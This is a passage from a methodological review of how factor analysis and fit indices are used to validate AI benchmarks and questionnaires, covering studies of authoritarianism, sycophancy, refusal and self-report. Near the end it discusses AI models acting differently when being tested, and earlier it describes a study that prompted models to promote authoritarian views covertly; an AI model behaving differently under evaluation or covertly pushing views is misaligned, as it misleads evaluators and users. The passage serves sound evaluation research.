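With a ρ of 0.15, the formula for repeated runs gives an effective sample about 17% smaller than the number of entries if each contributor submitted 10, and about 70% smaller if each submitted 100. Close copies of one system resemble each other more than this, so the real loss is probably larger, but thousands of entries should still leave a sizeable sample. Hardy and colleagues controlled for contributors in their later analyses but not when they compared factor structures, so they could be less confident in that comparison than if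 the entries had been independent.

### Seventeen AI models in 170 rows

AuAu, the benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, has the same problem in a more severe form. Einwiller and colleagues define authoritarianism as a combination of aggression that authorities approve, submission to those authorities, and attachment to conventional norms. They tested 17 AI models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States in four ways:

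- In the closed version, the AI model rated its agreement with statements from 15 questionnaires that psychologists had written for people.
- In the open version, it responded to the same statements in its own words, and three other AI models judged how far it agreed.
- In 120 short scenarios, it chose among five possible actions.
- In 1,000 realistic writing tasks about political issues, a judge checked whether the text endorsed authoritarian views.

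Einwiller and colleagues repeated everything except the writing tasks ten times. They then fitted a CFA model to each questionnaire and compared the results with cutoffs of 0.05 for RMSEA and 0.95 for CFI and GFI. One questionnaire gave no result in the open version, which left 29 fitted models. None met any of the three cutoffs. They concluded that the AI models' answers do not strictly follow the structures found in people.

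The table shows four of the results for closed answers.

| Questionnaire | Statements | Chi-square / df | RMSEA | CFI | GFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a Dangerous World, 1998 version (DW) | 10 | 2.9 | 0.106 | 0.913 | 0.893 |
| Belief in a Dangerous World, 2002 version (BDW) | 10 | 6.0 | 0.171 | 0.499 | 0.772 |
| Very Short Authoritarianism scale (VSA) | 6 | 12.8 | 0.263 | 0.660 | 0.886 |
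| Authoritarian Personality Characteristic (APC) | 46 | 3.8 | 0.129 | 0.372 | 0.396 |

These numbers reveal how many respondents the program counted. Rearranging the formula for RMSEA gives

N − 1 = (χ²/df − 1) / RMSEA²

For DW, this is (2.911 − 1) / 0.106², or about 170. For VSA, it is (12.778 − 1) / 0.263², also about 170. The paper's appendix confirms that each row is one repetition of one AI model, and 17 × 10 = 170.

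Some of these rows are identical. YandexGPT 5 Lite gave the same set of answers to the six VSA statements in all ten repetitions. EuroLLM was much less consistent, and its most common answer to a VSA statement appeared in only 45% of its repetitions on average. If an AI model refused to answer in some repetitions, the researchers filled the gap with its average answer from the other repetitions, which made its rows more alike. The 17 AI models are also not all independent, since four are successive training stages of one 7-billion-parameter system, Olmo 3.

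For 14 of the 15 questionnaires, chi-square was between 2.9 and 6.0 times the degrees of freedom. Repetition alone could produce these ratios if ρ were between about 0.46 and 0.74, which is plausible given how consistently many of the AI models answered. The formula is only approximate with 17 AI models, but it shows that most of the questionnaires could have failed the RMSEA cutoff even if their factor structures were correct. The exception is VSA, whose ratio of 12.8 is above 10, the maximum the formula allows for ten repetitions.

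### What the four rows have in common

GFI is nearly the same for DW and VSA (0.893 and 0.886), although their CFIs are 0.913 and 0.660 and VSA's RMSEA is more than twice DW's. GFI ignores the degrees of freedom, so it doesn't account for DW's misfit being spread over 35 restrictions and VSA's over only 6. APC's GFI is low partly because APC has 46 statements. Even with 170 independent respondents, a correct model of those statements would have an expected GFI of only about 0.80.

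VSA also has a problem with its content. It measures each of its three factors with two statements, one of which is reverse-scored. For submission, one statement praises young people who defy authority, and the other calls for discipline and unity behind leaders. These are opposite attitudes, so the answers should correlate positively after reverse-scoring. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that rises with the correlations among items, was −1.64. If the two statements have similar variances, this implies a correlation of about −0.45, which means that AI models that agreed with one statement tended to agree with the other.

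This looks like a general tendency to agree. If an AI model tends to agree with everything, its answers look consistent when all the statements are scored in the same direction and inconsistent when half of them are reversed. The other questionnaires fit that explanation. Four of the 15 have no reverse-scored statements according to the benchmark's list, and their alphas in the closed version are all above 0.83. Of the other 11, only APC has an alpha that high.

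DW and BDW are the most revealing pair because their statements are almost identical. The benchmark lists no reverse-scored statements for DW, even though several describe the world as safe. If the researchers scored DW that way, its alpha of 0.89 means that AI models that agreed the world is dangerous also tended to agree that it is safe. BDW reverses the statements about safety, and its alpha is −0.20. DW, the best-fitting questionnaire in the closed version, may therefore have measured readiness to agree more than belief in a dangerous world.

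Reverse-scoring never affects fit, so it cannot explain why DW has the much higher CFI. The difference might come from the answer scales, since DW offers five options, including a neutral midpoint, and BDW offers six with no neutral option. In the open version, where the AI models did not have to choose from a scale, the two questionnaires had the same RMSEA (0.098) and similar CFIs (0.844 and 0.874).

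### Open answers and realistic behaviour

Einwiller and colleagues report that open answers fitted systematically better than closed ones, and suggest that freer responses produce patterns closer to those of people. RMSEA was lower (better) for the open version in all 14 questionnaires that had results for both versions, but CFI was higher (better) in only eight and lower in the other six.

Noise could explain this pattern. The fit of a model with no factors can be calculated from the published chi-squares and CFIs. For DW, that model's chi-square exceeds its degrees of freedom by about 770 with closed answers and about 360 with open ones. The excess is smaller with open answers in 13 of the 14 questionnaires, typically by about half, so the open answers were more weakly correlated. Weak correlations improve RMSEA even if the structure is wrong, and less consistent answers also reduce the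 effect of counting repetitions as respondents. The judges were one likely source of noise. In a check against human labels, they detected only 38% of the authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others.

A comparison with realistic behaviour is better evidence for the open version because it does not depend on fit indices. Einwiller and colleagues left out the three unfinished stages of Olmo 3 and calculated how often each of the other 14 AI models gave authoritarian responses in each part of the benchmark. They then correlated those rates with the rates in the realistic writing tasks.

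| Part of the benchmark | Correlation with realistic tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open answers | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Scenarios | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |
| Closed answers | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |

The open version predicted realistic behaviour and the closed version did not, but the intervals are so wide that the true correlations could be similar. All three intervals include a correlation of 0.4. The scoring may also have favoured the open version. One of the open version's three judges was the AI model Gemma 4, and a further-trained Gemma 4 judged the realistic tasks, so any bias in Gemma 4 could have raised the correlation. The closed answers needed no judge because the AI models chose an option.

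When the researchers used all three parts together to predict the realistic rate of an AI model they had left out, they explained about 35% of the variance (interval −11% to 67%). They concluded that open answers and scenarios provide valuable information at low cost, but that neither can fully replace realistic tasks when precision matters.

### One AI model answering hundreds of times

Some earlier studies took all their respondents from a single AI model. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave two personality questionnaires to 365 British adults and about 400 times to each of three GPT models. They treated each model as a population and each run as a person drawn from it. They acknowledged that a model might instead be more like a single person, in which case no number of runs could validate a questionnaire.

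The first questionnaire has 60 items and measures six traits. For GPT-3.5, the CFA produced factor correlations greater than 1, which is impossible. This can happen when items for different traits correlate more strongly than items for the same trait. If items correlate at 0.3 within each trait and 0.4 between traits, for example, the program can reproduce those correlations only with a factor correlation of 0.4/0.3 = 1.33. For GPT-4, the program never reached a solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so those items had no variance and the researchers could not analyse its answers. Answers to the second questionnaire, which measures dark traits such as sadism, had too little shared variance to factor for either of the other two GPT models.

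Peereboom and colleagues concluded that human questionnaires do not measure similar traits in AI models and that the traits may not exist in them. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. If an AI model's level of honesty were the same in all 400 runs, it would contribute nothing to the covariances. You could weigh one person 400 times and learn a lot about the scale but nothing about how people differ in weight. GPT-4 Turbo failed this test, but an AI model with very stable traits would fail it too.

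### Simulated people

Researchers can create more variation by asking an AI model to answer as many different people. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits using two sets of descriptions. One set described 1,000 real participants in a BBC survey, including their age, sex, education, occupation and income. The other contained 150 generic descriptions, each a few sentences long. The table includes the incremental fit index (IFI), which, like CFI, compares a factor model with one that has no factors.

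| Respondents | GFI | IFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the BBC survey | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 with survey descriptions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 with generic descriptions | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 with generic descriptions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

GPT-4 with the survey descriptions is missing because its covariance matrix was unusable. GPT-3.5 with the descriptions appeared to fit the human structure almost perfectly on GFI and RMSEA, but most of its loadings were below 0.5, and Petrov and colleagues attribute the good fit to these weak loadings. IFI is less affected by weak loadings and shows a clear gap.

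The GFIs for generic descriptions are low partly because the sample is small. With 150 respondents and 44 items, even a correct model would have an expected GFI of about 0.79. GPT-4's loadings with these descriptions were similar to the human loadings for four of the five traits.

Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, had five AI models each simulate about 1,000 students answering a 44-item questionnaire on motivation and study habits. They required a CFI above 0.90, an RMSEA below 0.05 and an SRMR below 0.08. The results for the original five-factor structure were:

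| AI model | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Mistral Large | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

SRMR met its cutoff for Gemini, GPT-4o and LLaMA, while CFI and RMSEA missed theirs for all five models. This can happen when scores are highly predictable from one another, because small errors in the correlations then raise RMSEA a lot but hardly affect SRMR. Gemini's simulated students were so consistent that, on average, their scores on four of the attributes predicted 92% of the variance in the fifth. Vogelsmeier and colleagues point out that real students' answers are much noisier.

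In both studies, every row in a given analysis came from one AI model, and the rows differed because the model was imitating different people. The factors therefore describe how that model portrays traits as going together in people. A researcher who wants to simulate a survey needs to know this, but the factors don't describe the model's own traits.

### People who rate a chatbot

The respondents can also be human when the subject is an AI model. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed eight items on whether a chatbot flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. In their third study, 295 people each read one of 16 conversations and rated the chatbot in it. The researchers tested a structure with three factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) that they had found in an earlier sample.

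The fit was mostly acceptable, with a CFI of 0.94 and an SRMR of 0.06, but the RMSEA of 0.11 was just above Rehani and colleagues' cutoff of 0.10. A single-factor model fitted much worse, with a chi-square 143.8 higher. When the researchers let the residuals of two items correlate, CFI rose to 0.97 and RMSEA fell to 0.08. One item is about the chatbot disagreeing with the user's points, and the other is about it questioning the user's assumptions. The researchers attribute the residual correlation to the items' similar meaning, but these are also the only two reverse-scored items on the scale, which could have the same effect. Because the researchers made this change after seeing the misfit, the revised model needs testing on new data.

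These respondents are separate people, so the sample is much sounder than 170 rows from 17 AI models. But it is less clear whether the factors describe the chatbots or the people rating them. Ratings can differ because the chatbots behaved differently or because two people saw the same behaviour differently, and the analysis combines both kinds of difference.

The study's design also created some of the correlation between factors. The researchers instructed half of the chatbots to be agreeable and flattering and the other half to challenge the user, so agreement and flattery varied together. Scores for uncritical agreement and obsequiousness correlated at 0.49. If the two groups were equal in size, the published averages imply that the instructions account for about 0.30 of the 0.49. Among people who rated the same kind of chatbot, the correlation would be about 0.27. A chatbot could agree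 with everything and never flatter anyone, but we could learn little about such a chatbot from this sample.

The structure may not hold for AI raters either. In a fourth study, GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 838 conversations from the same pool. People had rated the sycophantic chatbots 0.4 points higher than the others on excitement, while the AI raters rated them 1.9 to 2.2 points higher. The gaps on the other two factors grew much less in proportion. The three qualities may therefore be less distinct in AI ratings than in human ones. Rehani and colleagues did not report a factor analysis of the AI ratings, but running one, with one row per conversation, would be a natural next step.

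### Three explanations for poor fit

A questionnaire or benchmark may fit badly because the attribute does not exist in AI models, the items are unsuitable for measuring it, or the sample is badly formed. A fit index does not show which explanation is correct, but the explanations lead to different predictions.

If the attribute does not exist, better items and a better sample should not improve the fit, and the scores should fail to predict behaviour. The closed answers in AuAu are consistent with this, although the interval for their correlation with behaviour reaches 0.61. Einwiller and colleagues also gave the AI models a system prompt telling them to promote authoritarian views covertly. With this prompt, 15 of the 17 models agreed more with authoritarian statements and wrote more authoritarian text in the realistic tasks. AI models can evidently adopt an authoritarian stance that affects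 many kinds of response, but this doesn't show that they differ in authoritarianism when nobody instructs them.

If the items are unsuitable, changing them should improve the fit for the same AI models. The contrast between DW and BDW suggests that the answer scale and a tendency to agree had a large effect in AuAu. But new items may also fit poorly. The questionnaire written specifically for AI models and tested on 25 of them had a CFI of only 0.53. Human responses often fit poorly too. The CFI was 0.75 for the adults Peereboom and colleagues tested, and the IFI was 0.75 for the BBC participants. Missing a cutoff of 0.95 therefore doesn't show that an AI model differs from people.

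If the sample is causing the poor fit, changing the rows of data should change the fit. Einwiller and colleagues have published their responses, so researchers could test this. They could simulate data from a correct factor model, with 17 AI models, ten repetitions each and the observed consistency, and see how high RMSEA goes. They could also average each AI model's repetitions and refit the shortest questionnaires, although the resulting 17 rows would be too few for a firm conclusion.

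The first thing to fix in AuAu is the sample, because until then we can't learn much about the items or the attribute from its fit indices. A better sample would have many more AI models, ideally from separate families, and fewer repetitions of each. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested up to 192 AI models, so a sample several times larger than AuAu's is feasible.

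## Whether the factor that fits is the one intended

Even if a factor model closely fits results from hundreds of independent AI models, that fit doesn't test whether the factors are named correctly. In the study of eight safety benchmarks, swapping the names "truthfulness" and "contextual harm" would leave every loading, chi-square and RMSEA unchanged, because the names appear nowhere in the equations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their factor names as summaries of the loadings, not necessarily validated constructs. They add that consequential safety claims based on such factors need convergent and predictive evidence, which a fit index cannot supply.

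### Convergent, discriminant and criterion evidence

Convergent evidence is a strong correlation between scores that should measure the same attribute in different ways. If AI models that refuse more often on a multiple-choice benchmark also refuse more often in free replies, the result probably doesn't depend on either format. Discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation between scores that should measure different attributes. Without it, we can't rule out that two refusal benchmarks correlate only because some AI models do well on everything.

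The psychologists Campbell and Fiske combined these two kinds of evidence in 1959 by measuring each of several attributes with several methods. For example, an evaluator could measure refusal and truthfulness, each with a multiple-choice benchmark and a free-reply benchmark. If the correlation is 0.6 between benchmarks of the same attribute and 0.2 between benchmarks with the same format, the scores mainly reflect the attributes. If the two correlations are swapped, the scores mainly reflect the formats. A two-factor model would fit equally well in both cases, but in the second its factors would be "multiple choice" and "free reply".

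Criterion evidence relates a test score to something the attribute should affect outside the test, such as how often an AI model gives harmful help to real users. It matters because two tests can agree and still predict nothing about what a model does elsewhere.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for convergent and discriminant evidence across 56 benchmarks and 53 AI models. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its designers said it measured, which gave seven safety concepts, including refusal, over-refusal, bias and privacy, and four capability concepts, including reasoning and knowledge. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose scores depended on how the models formatted their answers. For the other 48, they ranked the models on each benchmark and correlated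 the rankings for every pair of benchmarks.

Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated consistently, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. Within refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content), the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The capability labels did not clearly separate reasoning from knowledge, because reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with other reasoning benchmarks.

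Desai and colleagues also analysed individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted an IRT model with a single trait for both and another with a separate trait for each, and compared how well each model predicted hidden responses. The table shows how much the separate traits raised the AUC for those responses. A gain near zero means one trait describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

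| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two with the same capability concept | 0.012 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |
| Two with the same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Two refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

An ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark can therefore share a trait about as easily as two capability benchmarks can. Two safety benchmarks with the same label share a trait less easily.

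The large gain for refusal and over-refusal agrees with the rankings, in which AI models that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other. The gain alone does not establish two attributes, because a single tendency to refuse would also produce a large gain unless the researchers first reversed the scoring of one benchmark. The shared-trait version assumes that a higher level of the trait raises the chance of passing every item, but a stronger tendency to refuse would raise one score and lower the other.

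Desai and colleagues do not treat weak correlations among safety benchmarks as proof of poor design, since a concept such as bias may have several parts. That is fair to the designers, but someone reading a single "bias" score still cannot assume that another bias benchmark would rank the AI models similarly. The results held for AI models released before and after October 2024, so they do not seem to depend on one generation of systems. Scoring method was again another possible explanation for the correlations, because whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge predicted their correlation better than whether they shared a concept.

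BBQ, often the only bias benchmark developers report when they release a commercial AI model, is one of the clearest cases. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the passage. An AI model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about what the passage implies. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average absolute correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

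Desai and colleagues had reason to expect this result, since an earlier factor analysis had placed BBQ with reasoning. They also found that DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, was closer to knowledge than to bias, by 0.14. They chose that comparison after seeing a high correlation in the same data, so its p-value of 0.002 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In both cases, the gap could partly reflect how weakly the bias benchmarks correlate with one another. A benchmark that depends on general ability will also correlate with almost any group of capability benchmarks, and they acknowledge that they did not control for this.

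### Capability as a rival cause

General capability can create a factor that looks like safety. Suppose two safety benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with capability and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and an evaluator might take this as convergent evidence for a safety attribute. The partial correlation estimates what remains after capability has been taken into account:

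(r₁₂ − r₁c r₂c) / √[(1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²)]

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two benchmarks, and r₁c and r₂c are their correlations with capability. If the benchmarks correlate at 0.6, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.22. Most of the apparent agreement would then come from capability.

This concern predates the recent factor studies. *Safetywashing* (2024), named after the practice of presenting capability gains as progress on safety, compared dozens of AI models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities. It also warned that a low correlation does not show that a safety benchmark is good; a benchmark scored by coin flips would have a correlation near zero.

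*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that a factor interpreted as a capability can instead reflect the size of the AI models tested. This Oxford thesis analysed the scores of 4,395 AI models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 sets of reasoning tasks. An exploratory model with five factors had a CFI above 0.95 and an RMSEA of 0.088, which Kearns counted as acceptable. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the factors explained, and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside an AI model) predicted 47% of the differences between AI models on that factor.

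Kearns then rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped relation between capability and performance, and let model size influence the factors directly. Three sizeable factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns concludes that adding the size term showed the dominant factor was illusory. But the rescaling alone, without the size term, gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the size term can't be what removed the dominant factor. These shares also depend on how the program rotates the factors.

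A factor can correlate with model size and still measure something other than size. Larger AI models are usually more capable, so a real capability factor should correlate with size. Similarly, children's scores on a vocabulary test rise with age, but the test still measures vocabulary. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the relation between them remained. The thesis therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a well-fitting factor can depend heavily on a variable the analyst left out.

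The thesis included no safety benchmarks, but the problem is more serious for them. A factor that reflects both size and capability is still roughly what a capability evaluator wants, but a safety evaluator who finds the same factor has measured the wrong thing. One check is to add a separate capability score to the factor model and see whether the safety indicators still vary together. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the first principal component of all the benchmarks instead. That would be risky if most of the benchmarks measured refusal, because the first component could be the tendency to refuse, which is what the evaluator hoped to measure.

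### A questionnaire written for AI models

Questionnaires allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can check an AI model's answers against its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by Juan Manuel Contreras, did this with questionnaire items about how AI models behave, such as how readily they refuse or add disclaimers. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality tests, so a mismatch with behaviour might have meant only that the human traits did not apply to AI models.

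Contreras wrote 240 statements and 60 short scenarios, and put each of them to 25 AI models 30 times in separate conversations. The factor analysis used the 240 statements. It gave each of an AI model's 15 runs in the first half of the data a weight of 1/15, so the runs did not count as extra respondents. The usual procedure for choosing the number of factors suggested 19, many of them tiny. Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five, which kept 100 of the statements:

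- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- Guardedness: refusing ambiguous requests and being cautious.
- Boldness: being original, confident and opinionated.
- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help.

This questionnaire's strict CFA narrowly met its preregistered RMSEA criterion, but its CFI was only 0.528. Keeping only the six best statements per factor raised the CFI to 0.813, still below the required 0.90.

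The factors nevertheless replicated well. Contreras compared the loadings from the first 15 runs with those from the last 15, using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the loadings of statement i in the two halves, and a φ of 1 means the two sets of loadings are proportional. All five factors had a φ of at least 0.957. However, both halves came from the same 25 AI models, whose factor scores in one half correlated at 0.965 or more with their scores in the other. High congruence was therefore almost certain, and it is weak evidence that other AI models would show the same factors.

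Refitting without one developer at a time is a harder test. In 13 of the 17 refits, every factor kept a φ of at least 0.90. The lowest φ was 0.611, for verbosity when OpenAI's four AI models were left out. At least 90 of the 100 statements stayed on their original factor in every refit, so the structure does not come from any single developer, although the verbosity factor depends heavily on OpenAI's models.

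### Self-reports and behaviour

To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday requests. Three AI judges rated all the replies on the same five qualities as the questionnaire, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 on those qualities. The table shows correlations across the 25 AI models. The last column gives the reliability of the human ratings, meaning how consistently they separated the AI models.

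| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 | |

Noisy ratings can hide a real relation, because the highest expected correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For verbosity this maximum was about 0.56, so the observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of it. For guardedness the maximum was about 0.78, but the observed correlation was slightly negative. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness, for example, was a little below average, while the human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

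With only 25 AI models, each of these correlations is imprecise. The interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The result for guardedness also depends on the requests. On the four requests written to bring out caution, the correlation was 0.35 (interval −0.05 to 0.62), so some relation is possible. The average across the five factors is more precise, and its interval of −0.07 to 0.18 excludes even moderate agreement. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only weakly (0.12) with the length of the replies in words.

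On responsiveness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who had used only AI judges would have concluded that the responsiveness scale worked fairly well. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04) and is one of several that Contreras could have tested, but it is a good reason to include human ratings when validating a score.

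The published scoring key may partly explain the mismatch. An AI model gets a high responsiveness score by disagreeing with all 29 statements on that factor, including one about following instructions exactly and another about using one's own judgment about what the user needs. It gets a high deference score by disagreeing with all 26 statements on that factor, including one about matching the length of a reply to the complexity of the question. It is hard to see why disagreeing with that statement would be deferential. For guardedness and boldness, by contrast, agreeing with any statement raises the score.

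Each of these four scales therefore mixes its intended content with a tendency to agree or disagree. The three strongest correlations between the factor scores fit this explanation. Disagreeing with statements raises scores on both responsiveness and deference, which correlate at 0.43. Agreeing raises scores on boldness, which correlates at −0.63 with responsiveness, and on guardedness, which correlates at −0.64 with deference. The remaining correlations are weak, so a general readiness to agree cannot explain the whole pattern. Contreras acknowledges that this readiness may inflate the scales' consistency, and reports that average answers to forward and reversed statements within a factor differed by at most 0.22 points. But the average gap can be small even when AI models differ greatly in how readily they agree.

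A correction to the study shows that the structural statistics depend little on what a score means. An earlier version did not reverse the statements that loaded negatively when it calculated the factor scores. Its guardedness scores correlated at −0.42 with the corrected ones, so a higher score tended to indicate less guardedness. The correction did not change the loadings, the fit indices or the congruence coefficients.

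Factors that do well on one of fit, replicability and validity can thus do poorly on another. The questionnaire's factors fitted the data poorly by CFI, replicated well among the AI models tested, and mostly failed to predict behaviour. In Kearns's thesis, the factors fitted acceptably, but their meaning was in dispute.

### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

If human questionnaires measured separate traits in AI models, scores for different traits should also not correlate too strongly (discriminant evidence). In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 AI models 45 questionnaires on topics such as personality, values, emotion and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per AI model and ran a principal components analysis on the 45 scores. A single component explained 47.1% of the variance, and 32 of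 the 45 questionnaires correlated with it at more than 0.5 in absolute value.

That percentage probably overstates how much the full sets of answers have in common, because each questionnaire's score was its own first factor or component rather than the trait score its designers intended. If a general style of answering is the largest source of variation within many of the 45 questionnaires, this method picks out that style in each of them and discards much of the other variation. Even if the percentage is too high, the overlap is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the questionnaires as measures of different traits.

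To interpret the component, Plisiecki and colleagues asked the AI models to answer again as a typical human would. They then disagreed less with one another on many items. A score based on those items correlated at 0.864 with the component, which suggests that the component partly reflects how willing an AI model is to attribute experiences to itself.

Three raters who did not know the hypothesis also judged what agreeing with each of 289 items would imply about a person. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and items describing socially desirable qualities tended to correlate negatively. The six properties they rated explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items related to the component. The researchers therefore offer only a partial interpretation, in which the component combines claims of inner experience with a preference for socially acceptable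 answers. A more specific name would probably go beyond the evidence. A high score on an empathy or anxiety scale could thus come from something other than empathy or anxiety.

### Tests that agree with each other but not with behaviour

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 AI models human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They found the expected relations between test scores, but not between test scores and behaviour. As psychological theory predicts, sexism scores rose with racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need men's protection) rose with respect for authority (0.43), and hostile sexism fell as concern for fairness rose (−0.37).

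Jung and colleagues take this as confirmation of convergent validity, but with 17 AI models, the 95% interval for each correlation just includes zero. The first interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.77. The answers also depended on the format. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

They then compared each test with a realistic task. For sexism, the AI models wrote reference letters for men and women. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to a new city. For morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas. The test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, so models that gave less prejudiced answers on the tests tended to show more bias in the tasks.

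The criterion also needs validating, and each test had only one task per attribute. Within families of related AI models, the larger ones tended to show more bias in their neighbourhood recommendations but score lower on the racism test. Larger AI models may know more about which neighbourhoods are rich and which are segregated, and may also have learned to reject openly racist statements. Size could then produce a negative correlation even if the two kinds of prejudice were unrelated. Even so, a developer who relied on the questionnaire would have picked the wrong AI model for the task. Similarly, the closed answers in the benchmark of authoritarian attitudes were almost unrelated to behaviour in realistic writing tasks.

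Jung and colleagues chose not to run a factor analysis. They treated each AI model as an individual and argued that researchers do not yet know what counts as a proper sample of such individuals. Their study shows that researchers can test a score against behaviour without first settling its factor structure, although a comparison across 17 AI models also has the sampling problem.

### When an AI model shifts all its answers alike

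Criterion evidence is also necessary because an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. If it becomes uniformly more cautious during a test, the effect in the IRT formula is the same as raising its trait θ by some amount δ:

P(pass) = F(a(θ + δ − b))

An AI model whose ordinary trait level is θ + δ would produce exactly this pattern. The model still passes easy items more often than hard ones, so the pattern doesn't look odd. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a uniform change in behaviour under evaluation can resemble ordinary behaviour at a different level of ability.

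Fit indices also can't show whether being tested shifts every AI model's scores by the same amount, because they don't depend on average scores. If the shift is larger for some AI models than for others, these differences add to the factor's variance, and the same one-factor model can still fit perfectly. The factor would then partly measure how much each AI model changes when tested. Evaluators can detect this only by comparing test scores with behaviour in ordinary use or with earlier results for the same AI model.

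### Is good structure a necessary condition?

Defenders of structural tests can reply that they treat good fit as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. On their account, a score that fails the test cannot be a measure of one attribute, and one that passes is worth putting through the more demanding checks against behaviour. Stewart and colleagues used their HarmBench analysis this way, to reject an interpretation rather than confirm one.

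The reply is right about what the tests can do, but the condition is necessary only for the claim that differences in the score reflect differences in a single attribute. A weighted index of unlike outcomes doesn't depend on that claim. The Apgar score, which Desai and colleagues give as an example, adds up five signs of a newborn's condition that need not correlate. On Borsboom's account, even a score meant to measure a single attribute can still measure it, though imperfectly, when other causes also affect the score.

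Passing a cutoff is an even weaker condition, because a correct factor model can fail a cutoff in a small sample. An evaluator needs any second attribute to be too small to change the decision. A fit index does not measure this directly, but a comparison of factor models sometimes can.

The difference between necessary and sufficient is easy to overlook once a factor has a name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues state the limits of their factor names in the discussion, but in the abstract they write that "refusal strictness, truthfulness, and contextual harm" explain most of the differences between AI models. A reader who sees only the abstract will reasonably assume that the second factor measures truthfulness. A label such as "the factor shared by TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer" would be clumsier, but it would not go beyond what the analysis established.
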